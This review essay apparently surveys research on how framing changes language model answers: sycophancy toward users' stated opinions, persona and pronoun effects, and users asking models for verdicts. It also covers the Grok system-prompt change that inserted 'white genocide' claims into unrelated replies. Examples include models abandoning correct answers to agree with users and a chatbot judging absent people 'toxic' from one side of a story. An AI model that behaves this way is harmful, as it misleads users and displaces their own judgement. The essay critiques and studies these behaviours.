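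Users who claimed to be experts had no more influence than users who claimed to be beginners. Whether the opinion was stated in the first or third person mattered more. In one version the user wrote, in effect, "I am a professor of computer science, and I believe...", and in another the prompt described a professor and what "they believe". Across the seven models and three levels of expertise, the figures in the paper's tables average 62% agreement with first-person opinions and 46% with third-person ones. The paper's text gives a smaller gap, 13.6 percentage points.

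The tables also complicate the finding about expertise. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with users who called themselves beginners slightly more often than with those who called themselves experts (48.7% versus 45.8%). When the opinion belonged to someone else, it agreed with beginners 23.9% of the time and with experts 35.3%. Qwen2.5-7B showed almost the same pattern, but the differences in the other five models were smaller or reversed. So at least two models agreed more with experts, but only when the experts were third parties. Perhaps training taught them to defer to users regardless of credentials but to weigh other people's opinions according to who held them.

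#### Inside the model

Wang and colleagues then examined how the opinion affects Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B internally. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates its internal state. A technique called the *logit lens* applies the model's final step to the state at an earlier layer, to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. This produces a raw score, l, for each of the four options. The researchers rescaled it as

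DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

where l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four scores. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero.) If the raw scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the option with 3 gets (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The favourite always gets about 1.

In the first ten of Llama's 32 layers, the correct answer and the user's wrong answer had similar scores. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead when the user gave no opinion, but the wrong answer pulled ahead when the user gave one. In that case, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, which suggests that the opinion kept the model from settling on it. The word "Overridden" in the paper's title implies a different process, in which the model settles on the correct answer and then abandons it.

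To test whether the internal states caused the behaviour, the researchers swapped them between runs where the user gave an opinion and runs where the user gave none. Putting a state from a no-opinion run into an opinion run reduced Llama's agreement with the wrong answer by 36%. The reverse swap made Llama agree with the wrong answer in 47% of no-opinion runs. But the researchers made these swaps at the last layer, 32, where the state determines the answer almost directly, so swapping states is close to swapping the answers themselves. A swap near layer 19, where the preferences separate, would be a better test of how the opinion takes effect.

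For the pronoun, they measured how far each wording moved the model's predictions away from those for the plain question, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, are identical, and grows as they diverge. First-person and third-person opinions both had negligible effects until about layer 24. After that, the first-person wording moved the predictions faster and further. This shows that the difference appears late but does little to explain it, because by the last layer the measure compares the models' answers, and the experiment had already shown that first-person opinions change those more.

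The internal states also formed groups by pronoun, with little separation between levels of expertise. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't represent a user's expertise. Yet Llama's third-person states also grouped together, even though its rate of agreement differed by 11 percentage points between experts and beginners. This coarse measure of similarity can evidently miss distinctions that affect the answer.

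#### When "we" replaces "you"

A larger, newer experiment found a different ranking of the pronouns. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models about 42,600 factual questions with short answers. The user stated a correct or incorrect opinion, in 21 wordings.

They kept these cases apart because following a user is sometimes right. Their *sycophancy rate* is how often the model gets a question wrong after the user gives an incorrect opinion, among questions it answers correctly by itself. Their *correction rate* is how often it gets a question right after the user gives a correct opinion, among questions it gets wrong by itself. The sycophancy rate averaged about 20%, and the correction rate about 53%.

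When the prompt contained no opinion, the models answered about 57% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell most, to 28%, with the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" when X was wrong. "An expert in this area said the answer is X" caused the second-largest drop, 16 percentage points. Every wording with "I think" lowered accuracy less, even when the user claimed to be an expert. An unnamed expert therefore influenced these models more than the user did, whereas Wang and colleagues found that opinions had less influence when they belonged to someone other than the user.

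Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and smaller models, some of them several years old. In their questions a third party "believes" something, while in the newer study an expert "said" it, which sounds less tentative.

The result for "we" needs careful interpretation, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. A user who asks "What do we think?" has just supplied the answer, so a model that repeats it may be answering the question correctly. They also tested "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" The drop for that wording was at most 16 points, because the expert's wording had the second-largest drop, at 16. At least 13 of the 29 points therefore came from replacing "you" with "we" in the question, which changes whose opinion the user is asking for, and not from the influence of a shared opinion.

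### Telling the model to be one of the parties

A user can also put the model inside the story. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 relationship disputes, again from Reddit, on which human raters had disagreed about who was to blame. The models rated each dispute from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are strongly to blame), and the human average was 3.

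In one condition, the model judged the dispute as an outsider. In the other two, the prompt told it to imagine being the narrator or the narrator's opponent.

| Model | As an outsider | As the narrator | As the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.72 | 3.30 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.71 | 3.83 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame away from whichever party they were playing. GPT-4o moved 0.58 points towards blaming the others when it played the narrator, and 0.90 points towards blaming the narrator when it played the opponent. In each model, the two roles were about 1.5 points apart on a scale that spans four points.

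As an outsider, GPT-4o leaned slightly towards blaming the narrator, even though it had only the narrator's account. It took the narrator's side when it played the narrator, so the one-sided account was evidently not enough on its own to have that effect.

These scores are averages over 100 personas with randomly chosen ages, countries, politics and other traits, so the model already had one identity when it was given a second. Without a persona, GPT-4o's score as an outsider was 2.86. Liu and colleagues also reversed the order of the two options, which moved GPT-4o's outsider score by only 0.13 but Llama's by 0.34. That is almost as large as the 0.43 difference between Llama's scores as outsider and opponent, so Llama's lean towards the opponent is less certain than its lean towards the narrator.

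People in a dispute usually see more merit in their own side, and a model that imagines being one of them should probably do the same, so this shift isn't necessarily bias. The scores also don't show whether the model left out the other party's grievances or mentioned them but gave them less weight. Only leaving them out would change which considerations it treats as in scope. The distinction between an outsider and a participant still matters to users. Telling the model "Imagine you're my sister" could be a good way to hear the sister's likely complaints, but a poor way to find out who was right.

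### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) keeps the story fixed and changes only the question after it. In each story, someone witnesses a crime, and the offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The crime is assault, fraud or burglary, at one of four levels of severity. The fraud, for example, ranges from adding $20 to a travel expense to adding $20,000 to a department's travel budget with fabricated paperwork. The prompt then asks one of three questions:

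- "Is it right to report it in that situation?"
- "Do people report it in that situation?"
- "Do you report it in that situation?"

The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. With several wordings of each crime and relationship, there were 432 prompts for each question. Six models answered them: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3.

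On average, the models said more than 90% of the time that reporting the crime was right, and more than 90% of the time that they would report it themselves. They predicted that people would report it only about half the time. For all three questions, reporting became more likely as the crime grew more serious and less likely as the offender grew closer to the witness. The predictions about people were by far the most sensitive to both factors.

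The reasons also changed with the question. In one story, the witness's best friend breaks into a house and steals valuables. When asked what was right, o3-mini recommended reporting the friend and cited property rights, danger to others and justice. When asked what people do, it predicted that the witness would stay silent, because loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend might outweigh the legal duty.

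To measure this across all the answers, the researchers counted words that a standard dictionary links to values such as fairness and loyalty. Loyalty was more prominent in the predictions than in the other two sets of answers, which closely resembled each other. The dictionary is crude because it counts "family" and "company" as loyalty words, so an answer can score for loyalty just by mentioning who the offender is. The researchers found the same patterns with a second method, which classifies whole passages.

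This is a change in considerations rather than knowledge, since the models could explain why someone might protect a friend.

#### Problems with the "you" question

The stories describe the offender as "their best friend" or "their parent", where "their" refers to the witness. This wording stays the same when the question becomes "Do you report it?", so the prompt never says that the offender is the model's own friend or parent. The model could reasonably answer as a bystander with no personal tie to the offender. A version that began "You see your best friend..." would be a fairer test of whether the model weighs such ties in its own decisions.

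Because the models had to answer yes or no, they also couldn't point out that they can't witness crimes. DeepSeek gave a valid answer to only 82% of the "you" questions, compared with over 99% of the others. The paper attributes invalid answers mainly to technical failures, but those should have affected all three questions about equally. Some of DeepSeek's invalid answers may have been refusals to answer for itself.

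The pattern also does not hold in every model. The researchers tested four variants of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and training. One answered that reporting was right 57.7% of the time but that people would do it 74.7% of the time, which reverses the usual gap. Two others answered in favor of reporting much less often when asked what "you" would do than when asked what is right. For one of these, the rates were 83.5% for what is right, 52.6% for what "you" would do, and 11.1% for what people would do. A developer's training choices can evidently change how closely a model's answers about what someone would do match its answers about what is right.

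The paper has no data on how often real witnesses would report these crimes, so the models may underestimate or overestimate reporting. Four people marked a sample of 80 stories, but the paper describes their task as deciding whether each crime *should* be reported.

#### Predicting someone else's politics

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, also compared a model's own answers with its predictions, though they call this a difference between first-person and third-person framing. They gave 12 models the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place a person on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The prompt first gave the model a moral outlook, mostly through moral-questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected a value such as loyalty.

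The effect of each value is the distance between the model's position after endorsing the value and its position after rejecting it. If the positions differ by Δe on the economic axis and Δs on the social axis, the distance is √(Δe² + Δs²). The table gives the average over the 12 models for each of four prompts. The first presents the questionnaire answers as the model's own. The second attributes them to another person, whose politics the model has to predict. In the third, the model is a political strategist who wants to appeal to a voter with those answers. The fourth has no questionnaire and states only that the model strongly endorses or rejects the value.

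| Moral value | The model's own answers | Predict another person | Appeal to a voter | "You strongly endorse/reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty (deontology) | 3.07 | 2.60 | 4.56 | 4.01 |
| Greatest overall benefit (utilitarianism) | 3.67 | 5.37 | 6.08 | 3.31 |
| Care | 7.92 | 8.59 | 10.96 | 9.64 |
| Fairness | 8.62 | 8.65 | 11.65 | 8.87 |
| Loyalty | 6.16 | 7.28 | 9.04 | 8.98 |
| Authority | 7.61 | 8.55 | 10.15 | 9.89 |
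| Purity | 5.52 | 5.99 | 7.39 | 7.50 |

The shift was larger in the prediction than in the model's own answers for six of the seven values, though only slightly for fairness. The strategist produced larger shifts than either. Yuan and colleagues suggest that third-person wording loosens constraints on the models.

In the last column, a blunt "You strongly endorse..." produced larger shifts than the third-person prompt for every value except utilitarianism, which casts doubt on the idea that "you" restrains them. The task seems a better explanation than the pronoun. A model predicting a stranger's politics from a questionnaire has little else to go on, and a strategist has a reason to exaggerate the voter's views. When the model answers for itself, the questionnaire may have less influence because the answers also reflect whatever political leanings training gave it.

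### Stated values and chosen actions

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal through their choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar distinction to ten models. It measured stated values with a 40-item psychological questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they resemble the people in short descriptions. The questionnaire gives a score for each of ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence.

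For the choices, the team took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible actions, each expressing one of the ten values. The models answered 15,000 questions, choosing one of four actions in each. The team then compared how often a model chose each value with the model's score for that value on the questionnaire.

The questionnaire answers and the choices matched poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 human participants. A correlation across only ten values is imprecise, so the difference between models and people means little. But both correlations are much lower than one would expect if the questionnaire and the choices measured the same thing.

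The ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, and the average human profile correlated with theirs at 0.99. Such close agreement between very different respondents suggests that the choices depended heavily on the options offered. For someone who wants advice about a family quarrel, the benevolent action may be better than the one that pursues power. If so, the choices show which advice seemed sensible and only indirectly what the respondent values. Individual people differed widely from one another, but each answered only about 110 questions, so some of that variation is chance.

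A second experiment compared recognising a value with acting it out. Four models prompted to pick the action that best fitted a given value were right 88.7% of the time on average. Their accuracy fell when they were told to impersonate someone who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for the value "achievement".

Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", but the persona may instead have brought in considerations that the instruction to match a value had excluded. A person who prizes achievement may sometimes put a sick child or a safe income ahead of the most ambitious option, and a model that portrayed such a person realistically would lose marks for it.

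### Is "What would you do?" a window or another frame?

A user who asks a model what it would do presumably wants to know what the model itself is inclined to do. That makes sense only if the model has a disposition, meaning a tendency that stays the same when the question is reworded and also governs how the model acts.

Some of the evidence suggests that a direct first-person question does reveal a model's own leanings. Six models from five companies answered that they would nearly always report a crime, but their predictions for people were very different, so they weren't just interpreting "you" as "a typical person". When Huang and colleagues reworded their instructions five times, the models' choices hardly changed, though their questionnaire scores changed more. In the political study, most moral outlooks changed a model's own answers less than its predictions, as would be expected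 if the model had leanings of its own. Since developers try to train models to do what is right, close agreement between "should" and "would" may just mean that the training worked.

On the other reading, a model has to interpret "you" before it can answer, because it has no best friend and has never seen a burglary. It could answer as a program that can't call the police, as an ideal witness, or as a human in the same position. If it answers as an ideal witness, "Do you report it?" becomes another way of asking what is right, and the two answers will agree whatever the model would really do. Small changes in wording can also affect which interpretation it uses. Grok, xAI's chatbot, reportedly responded differently to a question when "one" replaced "you".

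Stable answers fit both readings, because a frame that always evokes the same upright persona would produce them too. These experiments provide no evidence about actions, since the models only rated, predicted or picked from a list, and none had a way to report anyone. A better test would give a model a realistic task in which it comes across a fraud and can report it. If its conduct matched its answer for "you" in cases where that differed from its answer for what is right, we would have learned something from the direct question that we hadn't from the moral one. The OLMo variants would be good candidates, because their answers to the two questions differ.

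Until someone runs that test, it is safer to treat "What would you do?" as another way of asking "What should I do?", at least with models like the six in the main experiment. Someone who wants to know why a decent person might hesitate to report a friend would probably learn more by asking what people do and why.

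## Asking for a verdict: usage records and experiments on oracular questions

A user who asks "Should I leave him?" wants the model to decide something that depends on the user's own values. The experiments described so far used questions researchers had chosen, so they can't show how often people ask for such verdicts. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked for these oracular questions in real chat records and tested what makes people ask them. They also measured how often models supply the verdict and tried to make models do so less often.

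### Eight roles that users give a model

Cheng and colleagues sort personal questions into four tasks, two about the user's beliefs and two about the user's actions. For each task, the model can have an oracular role, in which the user asks it to judge, or an alternative role that leaves the judgement to the user.

| Task | Oracular role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs: understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
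| Beliefs: judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Actions: choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Actions: writing to someone | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

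When users ask for a verdict, they assign the model a role implicitly. Someone who asks whether their manager was unfair makes the model an evaluator without an explicit instruction, such as "You are a lawyer" in a system prompt.

The researchers began with nine roles from an earlier study of relationship advice, then sorted batches of 100 real messages until no new roles appeared. They interpreted doubtful cases cautiously. They assigned the strategist role to a request for "a good place to start" because the user isn't asking for a single answer. A message such as "I am feeling sad" gets no role, because the words alone don't show whether the user wants advice. The typology also excludes factual questions, fiction and translation.

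The distinction is least convincing for writing. The model is a ghost-writer in both of the following cases. A user who wants a text saying "I can't make it" has already decided to cancel and only needs the words, while a user who asks for an apology after a serious quarrel may be handing over the decision about what to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues take no position on which judgements people may reasonably hand over, so a count of oracular questions doesn't measure how often people were wrong to ask them.

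### How reliable the labels are

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each message one of the eight roles or a ninth label meaning that none applied. To check it, two expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance. Raw agreement was just over 70%, and random choices among nine labels would match about 11% of the time, which gives κ ≈ (0.70 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.66. The judge's actual kappas were 0.71 and 0.65 with the two annotators. The annotators' kappa with each other was about 0.67, so the judge agreed with them roughly as well as a third annotator would have.

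That still leaves disagreement over nearly three labels in ten. Many messages contain more than one request, and the raters had to decide which was dominant. One annotator also checked 100 messages that the judge had assigned no role, and agreed in 98 cases. The judge therefore seems to miss few personal questions, though it may confuse one role with another.

### How common oracular questions are

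The public records came from WildChat and ThoughtTrace. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024, and a loose filter for anything personal left 60,376 English messages. ThoughtTrace has 8,526 messages, written by 1,058 people in 2026. Only 18% of the filtered WildChat messages and 38% of the ThoughtTrace messages fitted any of the eight roles. Most of the rest were requests for code, facts or fiction, or were not questions.

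Among messages with a role, over 90% of those about beliefs were oracular in both WildChat and ThoughtTrace. Requests about actions were more evenly split. When people were choosing what to do, 44% of requests in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace were oracular. For writing, the shares were 56% and 52%.

The 90% may be due in large part to how people ordinarily phrase questions in English. People who wonder about a friend's message tend to ask "Is she upset?" and rarely ask for several interpretations of the text. Cheng and colleagues devised the alternative roles as counterparts to the oracular ones, and acknowledge that these alternatives may not be common in practice. Someone who asks a blunt question may still treat the answer as one opinion among several.

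Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give a better idea of how often such exchanges become worrying. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The tool rated each conversation for three potential harms: the user could come to hold false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the model, or let it make decisions and take actions that should reflect the user's own values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe rating, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

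Some of the patterns Sharma and colleagues describe are extreme versions of Cheng and colleagues' roles. As an evaluator, the model called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. As a ghost-writer, it wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change. Sharma and colleagues' rate is not comparable with the shares above because they counted risky conversations rather than forms of question. But the two records suggest that asking for a verdict is common and that severe dependence on verdicts is rare.

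### Trends over time, and what 52 people can show

In WildChat, interpreter and evaluator questions rose over time as a share of personal questions (both with a correlation of 0.55), while strategist questions fell (−0.72). These correlations measure how closely each trend follows a straight line, not how quickly the share changed. When the shares were calculated out of all messages in the filtered set, only the rise in interpreter questions remained statistically significant.

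Public collections may not resemble what people write in private, so Cheng and colleagues built a tool that labelled each message in people's donated chat histories and gave the researchers only the labels, not the text. Fifty-two people in the United States donated 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The oracular share of their personal questions rose over that time, with a correlation of 0.80. Decision-maker and interpreter questions rose, while strategist questions fell.

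The sample is too small and selective to show how common oracular questions are among the public. Donors needed more than 50 past conversations and had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters, so only 139 of the 932 people who started the survey qualified, and only 52 of those finished. The sample is also too small for most comparisons between groups. For example, older donors seemed to ask fewer oracular questions, but the estimate was compatible with no difference.

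Oracular questions rose from 7.3% of all messages in the earliest three months to 13.0% in the latest, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The earliest period contains 82 messages from three people, so 7.3% is six messages, while the latest contains 23,714 messages from all 52 people. The apparent change in habits could therefore come partly from a change in who was using the product. Having 140,000 messages doesn't solve this, because messages from the same person tend to be alike.

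The donations are more useful for checking the public records. Oracular forms again dominated questions about beliefs, while requests about actions were more mixed, so that pattern isn't limited to people who agree to publish their chats. Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a donor's message asked for a decision rose by about 35% a year when it was about work or learning, but showed no clear change when it was about relationships.

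Sharma and colleagues also found an increase. In conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed. Cheng and colleagues have a similar problem, because their donors used different models over the four years.

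### What people think they ask for

Before donating their usage records, the 52 participants ranked how they had used AI over the past six months. Only 12 correctly identified their most frequent role. As a group they ranked decision-maker fourth, but it came first in the records. They ranked deliberator second, and it came second to last.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their oracular use. The survey's wording may account for some of the gap. It described the deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment". Someone who looked up mortgage rates before buying a flat could choose that description, but the judge model would probably label their messages as factual and leave them out. The decision-maker description, "Decide what I should do", was much narrower.

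After seeing an analysis of their own records, 23 donors said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and four said too little. The most common intention, reported by 19 donors, was to rely on AI less for verdicts. The tool had labeled oracular use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself". The first label is unflattering, so the wording could have prompted some of the regret. The study did not measure whether anyone's habits changed.

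### Do people ask an AI for more verdicts than they ask a person?

To find out whether people treat an AI differently than they treat a person, Cheng and colleagues had 520 participants discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer or contact someone they had lost touch with. Of these, 266 knew they were talking to an AI (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). The other 254 thought they were talking to another participant, but were actually talking to one of the same three models, which had instructions to play a human and replied after realistic delays.

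Oracular questions made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. About 65% of the people writing to the AI sent at least one, compared with 51% of those writing to the supposed human. Most of the gap came from requests for a decision, which made up 13.9% of messages to the AI and 8.1% of messages to the supposed human. The difference remained after the researchers excluded 68 people who had doubted that their partner was human.

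The participants' beliefs about their partner can't explain the whole gap, because the partners also behaved differently. An instruction to play a human gives the model a persona, which may lead it to give less advice or talk more about itself. Only the first message avoids this problem, because participants wrote it before the partner replied. In that message, 29.7% of the AI group and 26.4% of the other group asked an oracular question, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so belief alone might still have a moderate effect, but the clear difference appeared only after the models started replying. A better test would show both groups the same replies and change only the label on the partner.

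Participants in the AI group first described AI with a metaphor, and a judge model rated each metaphor's warmth. People whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of asking at least one oracular question. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not try to change how anyone saw AI.

Participants who asked an oracular question also changed their minds more during the conversation, by an average of 1.16 points compared with 0.89 for those who did not. Cheng and colleagues point out that they may have been less decided to begin with. Opinions shifted by almost the same amount in the AI and human groups.

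#### How a chatbot's manner changes the questions

An earlier three-week study gives better evidence that a model's behaviour affects what people ask. Its organisers randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues applied their judge to its 95,405 messages. Oracular questions made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

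Sycophancy therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a chatbot that contradicted its users had the same effect. Perhaps people ask for more positions when a chatbot takes one, whether for or against them. The difference is small, about one extra oracular question per hundred messages, but participants were assigned at random, so differences between them are unlikely to explain it.

Cheng and colleagues add that oracular questions became significantly more common over the three weeks with the affirming chatbot (a correlation of 0.62) but not with the balanced one (0.40). With so few time points, those correlations are too close to show that the two trends differed. The kinds of question did change in a plausible way, with people increasingly asking the affirming chatbot to interpret them and other people, and the challenging one to judge what was right or wrong.

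### When a model supplies the verdict

Cheng and colleagues also labelled each response as oracular or not. If a user asks whether to do a PhD, a response that recommends it is oracular, with or without supporting facts. A response that only describes PhD programmes or helps the user reflect is not. The label shows whether the model treats the decision as part of its task, but not which considerations it raises, since either kind of response can mention every serious risk or none.

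The judge was again Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its agreement with the two annotators (kappas of 0.64 and 0.66) was a little below their agreement with each other (0.72).

When the researchers gave the same messages to several models, GPT-5.5 was the most oracular. On the ThoughtTrace messages, the small open models were generally less oracular than the large closed ones. Among the responses that ThoughtTrace's users had received, Grok's were most often oracular, and its lead was larger when the user had not asked for a verdict, so some models evidently offer verdicts without being asked.

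It is less clear how much the form of the question matters. Cheng and colleagues compare responses to oracular and non-oracular questions in charts, without giving the figures in the text, though they note that the affirming chatbot was especially oracular when users asked oracular questions. But the two sets contain different questions from different people. Nearly all the questions about beliefs are oracular, while the non-oracular ones are mostly about choices and writing, so a difference in the responses could come from the subject rather than the form.

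A paired design based on the typology would separate them. A researcher could describe one incident at work, end it with either "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" or the deliberator's question, and give both versions to the same model many times. Cheng and colleagues did not run this test, so their data don't show how much asking for a verdict changes the answer.

### Telling the model what the user wants

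They did test another frame with the question held fixed, by adding a statement of the user's goal to each message. There were three such goals:

- Self-discovery: the user wants to work the matter out alone.
- Fast answer: the user wants a direct answer as quickly as possible.
- Learning: the user wants lasting understanding and skill rather than a finished answer.

The researchers tested these on three closed models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main test used 903 messages that had originally received oracular responses. The self-discovery goal consistently made responses less oracular, and the learning goal did so slightly. The fast-answer goal made them more oracular.

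Choosing messages with oracular responses creates a bias, because some new responses would be less oracular by chance even with no added goal. This bias can't explain why the fast-answer goal had the opposite effect from the other two. The same pattern also appeared in a random sample of 600 messages.

In another version, the model chose which of the three goals the user had before answering. The closed models chose a fast answer as the goal for 49% to 58% of messages, and the open models for 0% to 8%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that assuming users want a fast answer helps explain why the closed models are more oracular. Model size could matter as much as whether a model is open or closed, since all the open models were small.

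It is also unclear which group judged the users better. Asked why they used AI for personal matters, 65% of the 52 donors chose an option saying it was faster or easier than asking a person. But 83% also said they gained new perspectives or possibilities from it. The same person may want a quick answer about what to wear to an interview and a long discussion about whether to take the job.

Stating the goal of self-discovery made responses less oracular. The researchers also tried a vaguer instruction, telling models to infer three plausible long-term goals for the user and give a probability for each, but this did not make responses significantly less oracular.

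#### Retraining a model to hold back

The team also retrained the four open models with Direct Preference Optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to give the better one relative to the worse one. In each of the 6,821 training pairs, the worse response was the original oracular one, and the better was a less oracular replacement written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Retraining reduced oracular responses by about as much as the prompts did.

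Gemini wrote the replacements and was also the main judge of the results, so the retrained models may partly have learned to give answers that Gemini rates as non-oracular.

### Rated quality and what people prefer

ArmoRM, a reward model (a model trained to score answers roughly as people would), gave less oracular responses lower quality scores, and the models whose oracular responses fell most tended to score lowest. The retrained models also asked more clarifying questions. A model that scores one answer at a time may rate a response that ends in a question as incomplete, even if the question improves the conversation.

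Human ratings show a similar but weaker tension. In one test, 198 people each judged ten pairs of responses, with one response in each pair from the original model and one from the retrained model. Half the people simply chose the response they preferred, and they picked the retrained model's 46% of the time. The other half chose while imagining that they wanted to reason about the situation for themselves, and they picked the retrained model's 53% of the time.

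Both results are statistically significant, but the second only just (p = 0.048), and the test treats a person's ten choices as if ten different people had made them. Neither group was far from an even split. People who want a quick answer seem to like the less oracular responses only slightly less than the originals, and people who want to think for themselves seem to like them only slightly more.

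Sharma and colleagues found the same tension in real feedback. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A developer who trains a model on such ratings could unintentionally make it more oracular.

A less oracular response is not always better for the user. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a blood-pressure tablet before a flight needs a clear warning about stopping suddenly more than an invitation to reflect. Cheng and colleagues meant their typology for questions in which personal values or circumstances matter, but many medical and legal questions also have factual parts with a right answer. An operator who adds "The user wants to figure the matter out themselves" to every message could weaken the answers to those questions. Neither the quality scores nor the preference test measured whether a response left out something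 the user needed to know.

### Prompts that cast the model as all-knowing

An all-knowing persona ("You are an oracle and you are never wrong") might make a model give verdicts more often or more confidently. A direct test would be to ask a model the same questions with and without that sentence. Five searches of arXiv, an archive of research papers, for oracle, omniscient, sage, divine and superintelligent personas found no such test.

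Some users cast models as authorities without a system prompt. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations, some with more than 100 exchanges, in which users called the model "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. We can't tell from these conversations whether these titles changed the answers, because nobody asked the same questions without them.

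A few experiments come close to testing requests for a verdict. In RoleMRC, for example, the user says a character's knowledge is unlimited, but the benchmark then tests answers drawn from supplied passages rather than personal verdicts.

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, tested a "sage" as a moral adviser. They compared it with a guardian angel, a rational counsellor and an exemplar of virtue, using five models and six dilemmas, including whether to report fraud at work. Human raters scored the conversations from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as support for the user's autonomy and recognition of emotion. The final score was

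final = mean × (1 − s / mean) = mean − s

where s is the standard deviation across the six qualities, so a persona lost marks for being uneven. The sage had the highest mean, 5.950, but its final score of 4.599 was third, behind the exemplar of virtue (5.363) and the guardian angel (4.864).

This sage's prompt was based on Socrates and instructed it to ask probing questions and refuse direct answers, which makes it almost the opposite of an oracle despite its name. The scoring also favoured restraint, giving top marks for neutrality to a model that turned the question back to the user even when asked for its opinion. There was no condition without a persona, so the scores can't show what difference the sage persona made.

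*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured the internal states of three open models using their responses in 275 roles, including "oracle", and as ordinary assistants. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. They also answered those questions as ordinary assistants. In Gemma 2 27B, "prophet" was among the five roles furthest from the ordinary assistant on the main dimension the researchers found, which hints that an all-knowing persona could change a model considerably. A judge model scored how fully each response played its role, but not whether it gave a verdict.

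This design supplies most of what a direct test would need. A researcher could replace the general questions with personal ones, generate the oracle's and the assistant's answers again, and label each pair with Cheng and colleagues' judge. An unrelated persona, such as a gardener, would serve as a control.

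## Incidents in real use, and experiments with tool-using agents

Companies sometimes edit the system prompts of chatbots already in public use, and the results can make the news. When a model has tools, a role or persona frame can change its actions as well as its text.

### A political topic in answers about baseball

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers questions that users of the social network X ask it in posts. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies. Most of the questions had nothing to do with South Africa, according to the news site Cheddar. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got a reply about violence against white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. These replies stopped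 within a few hours, and many were deleted.

The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt. VentureBeat reproduced the company's statement, which said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI also admitted the change had bypassed its review process. The company reversed the change, and its system prompts have since appeared on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

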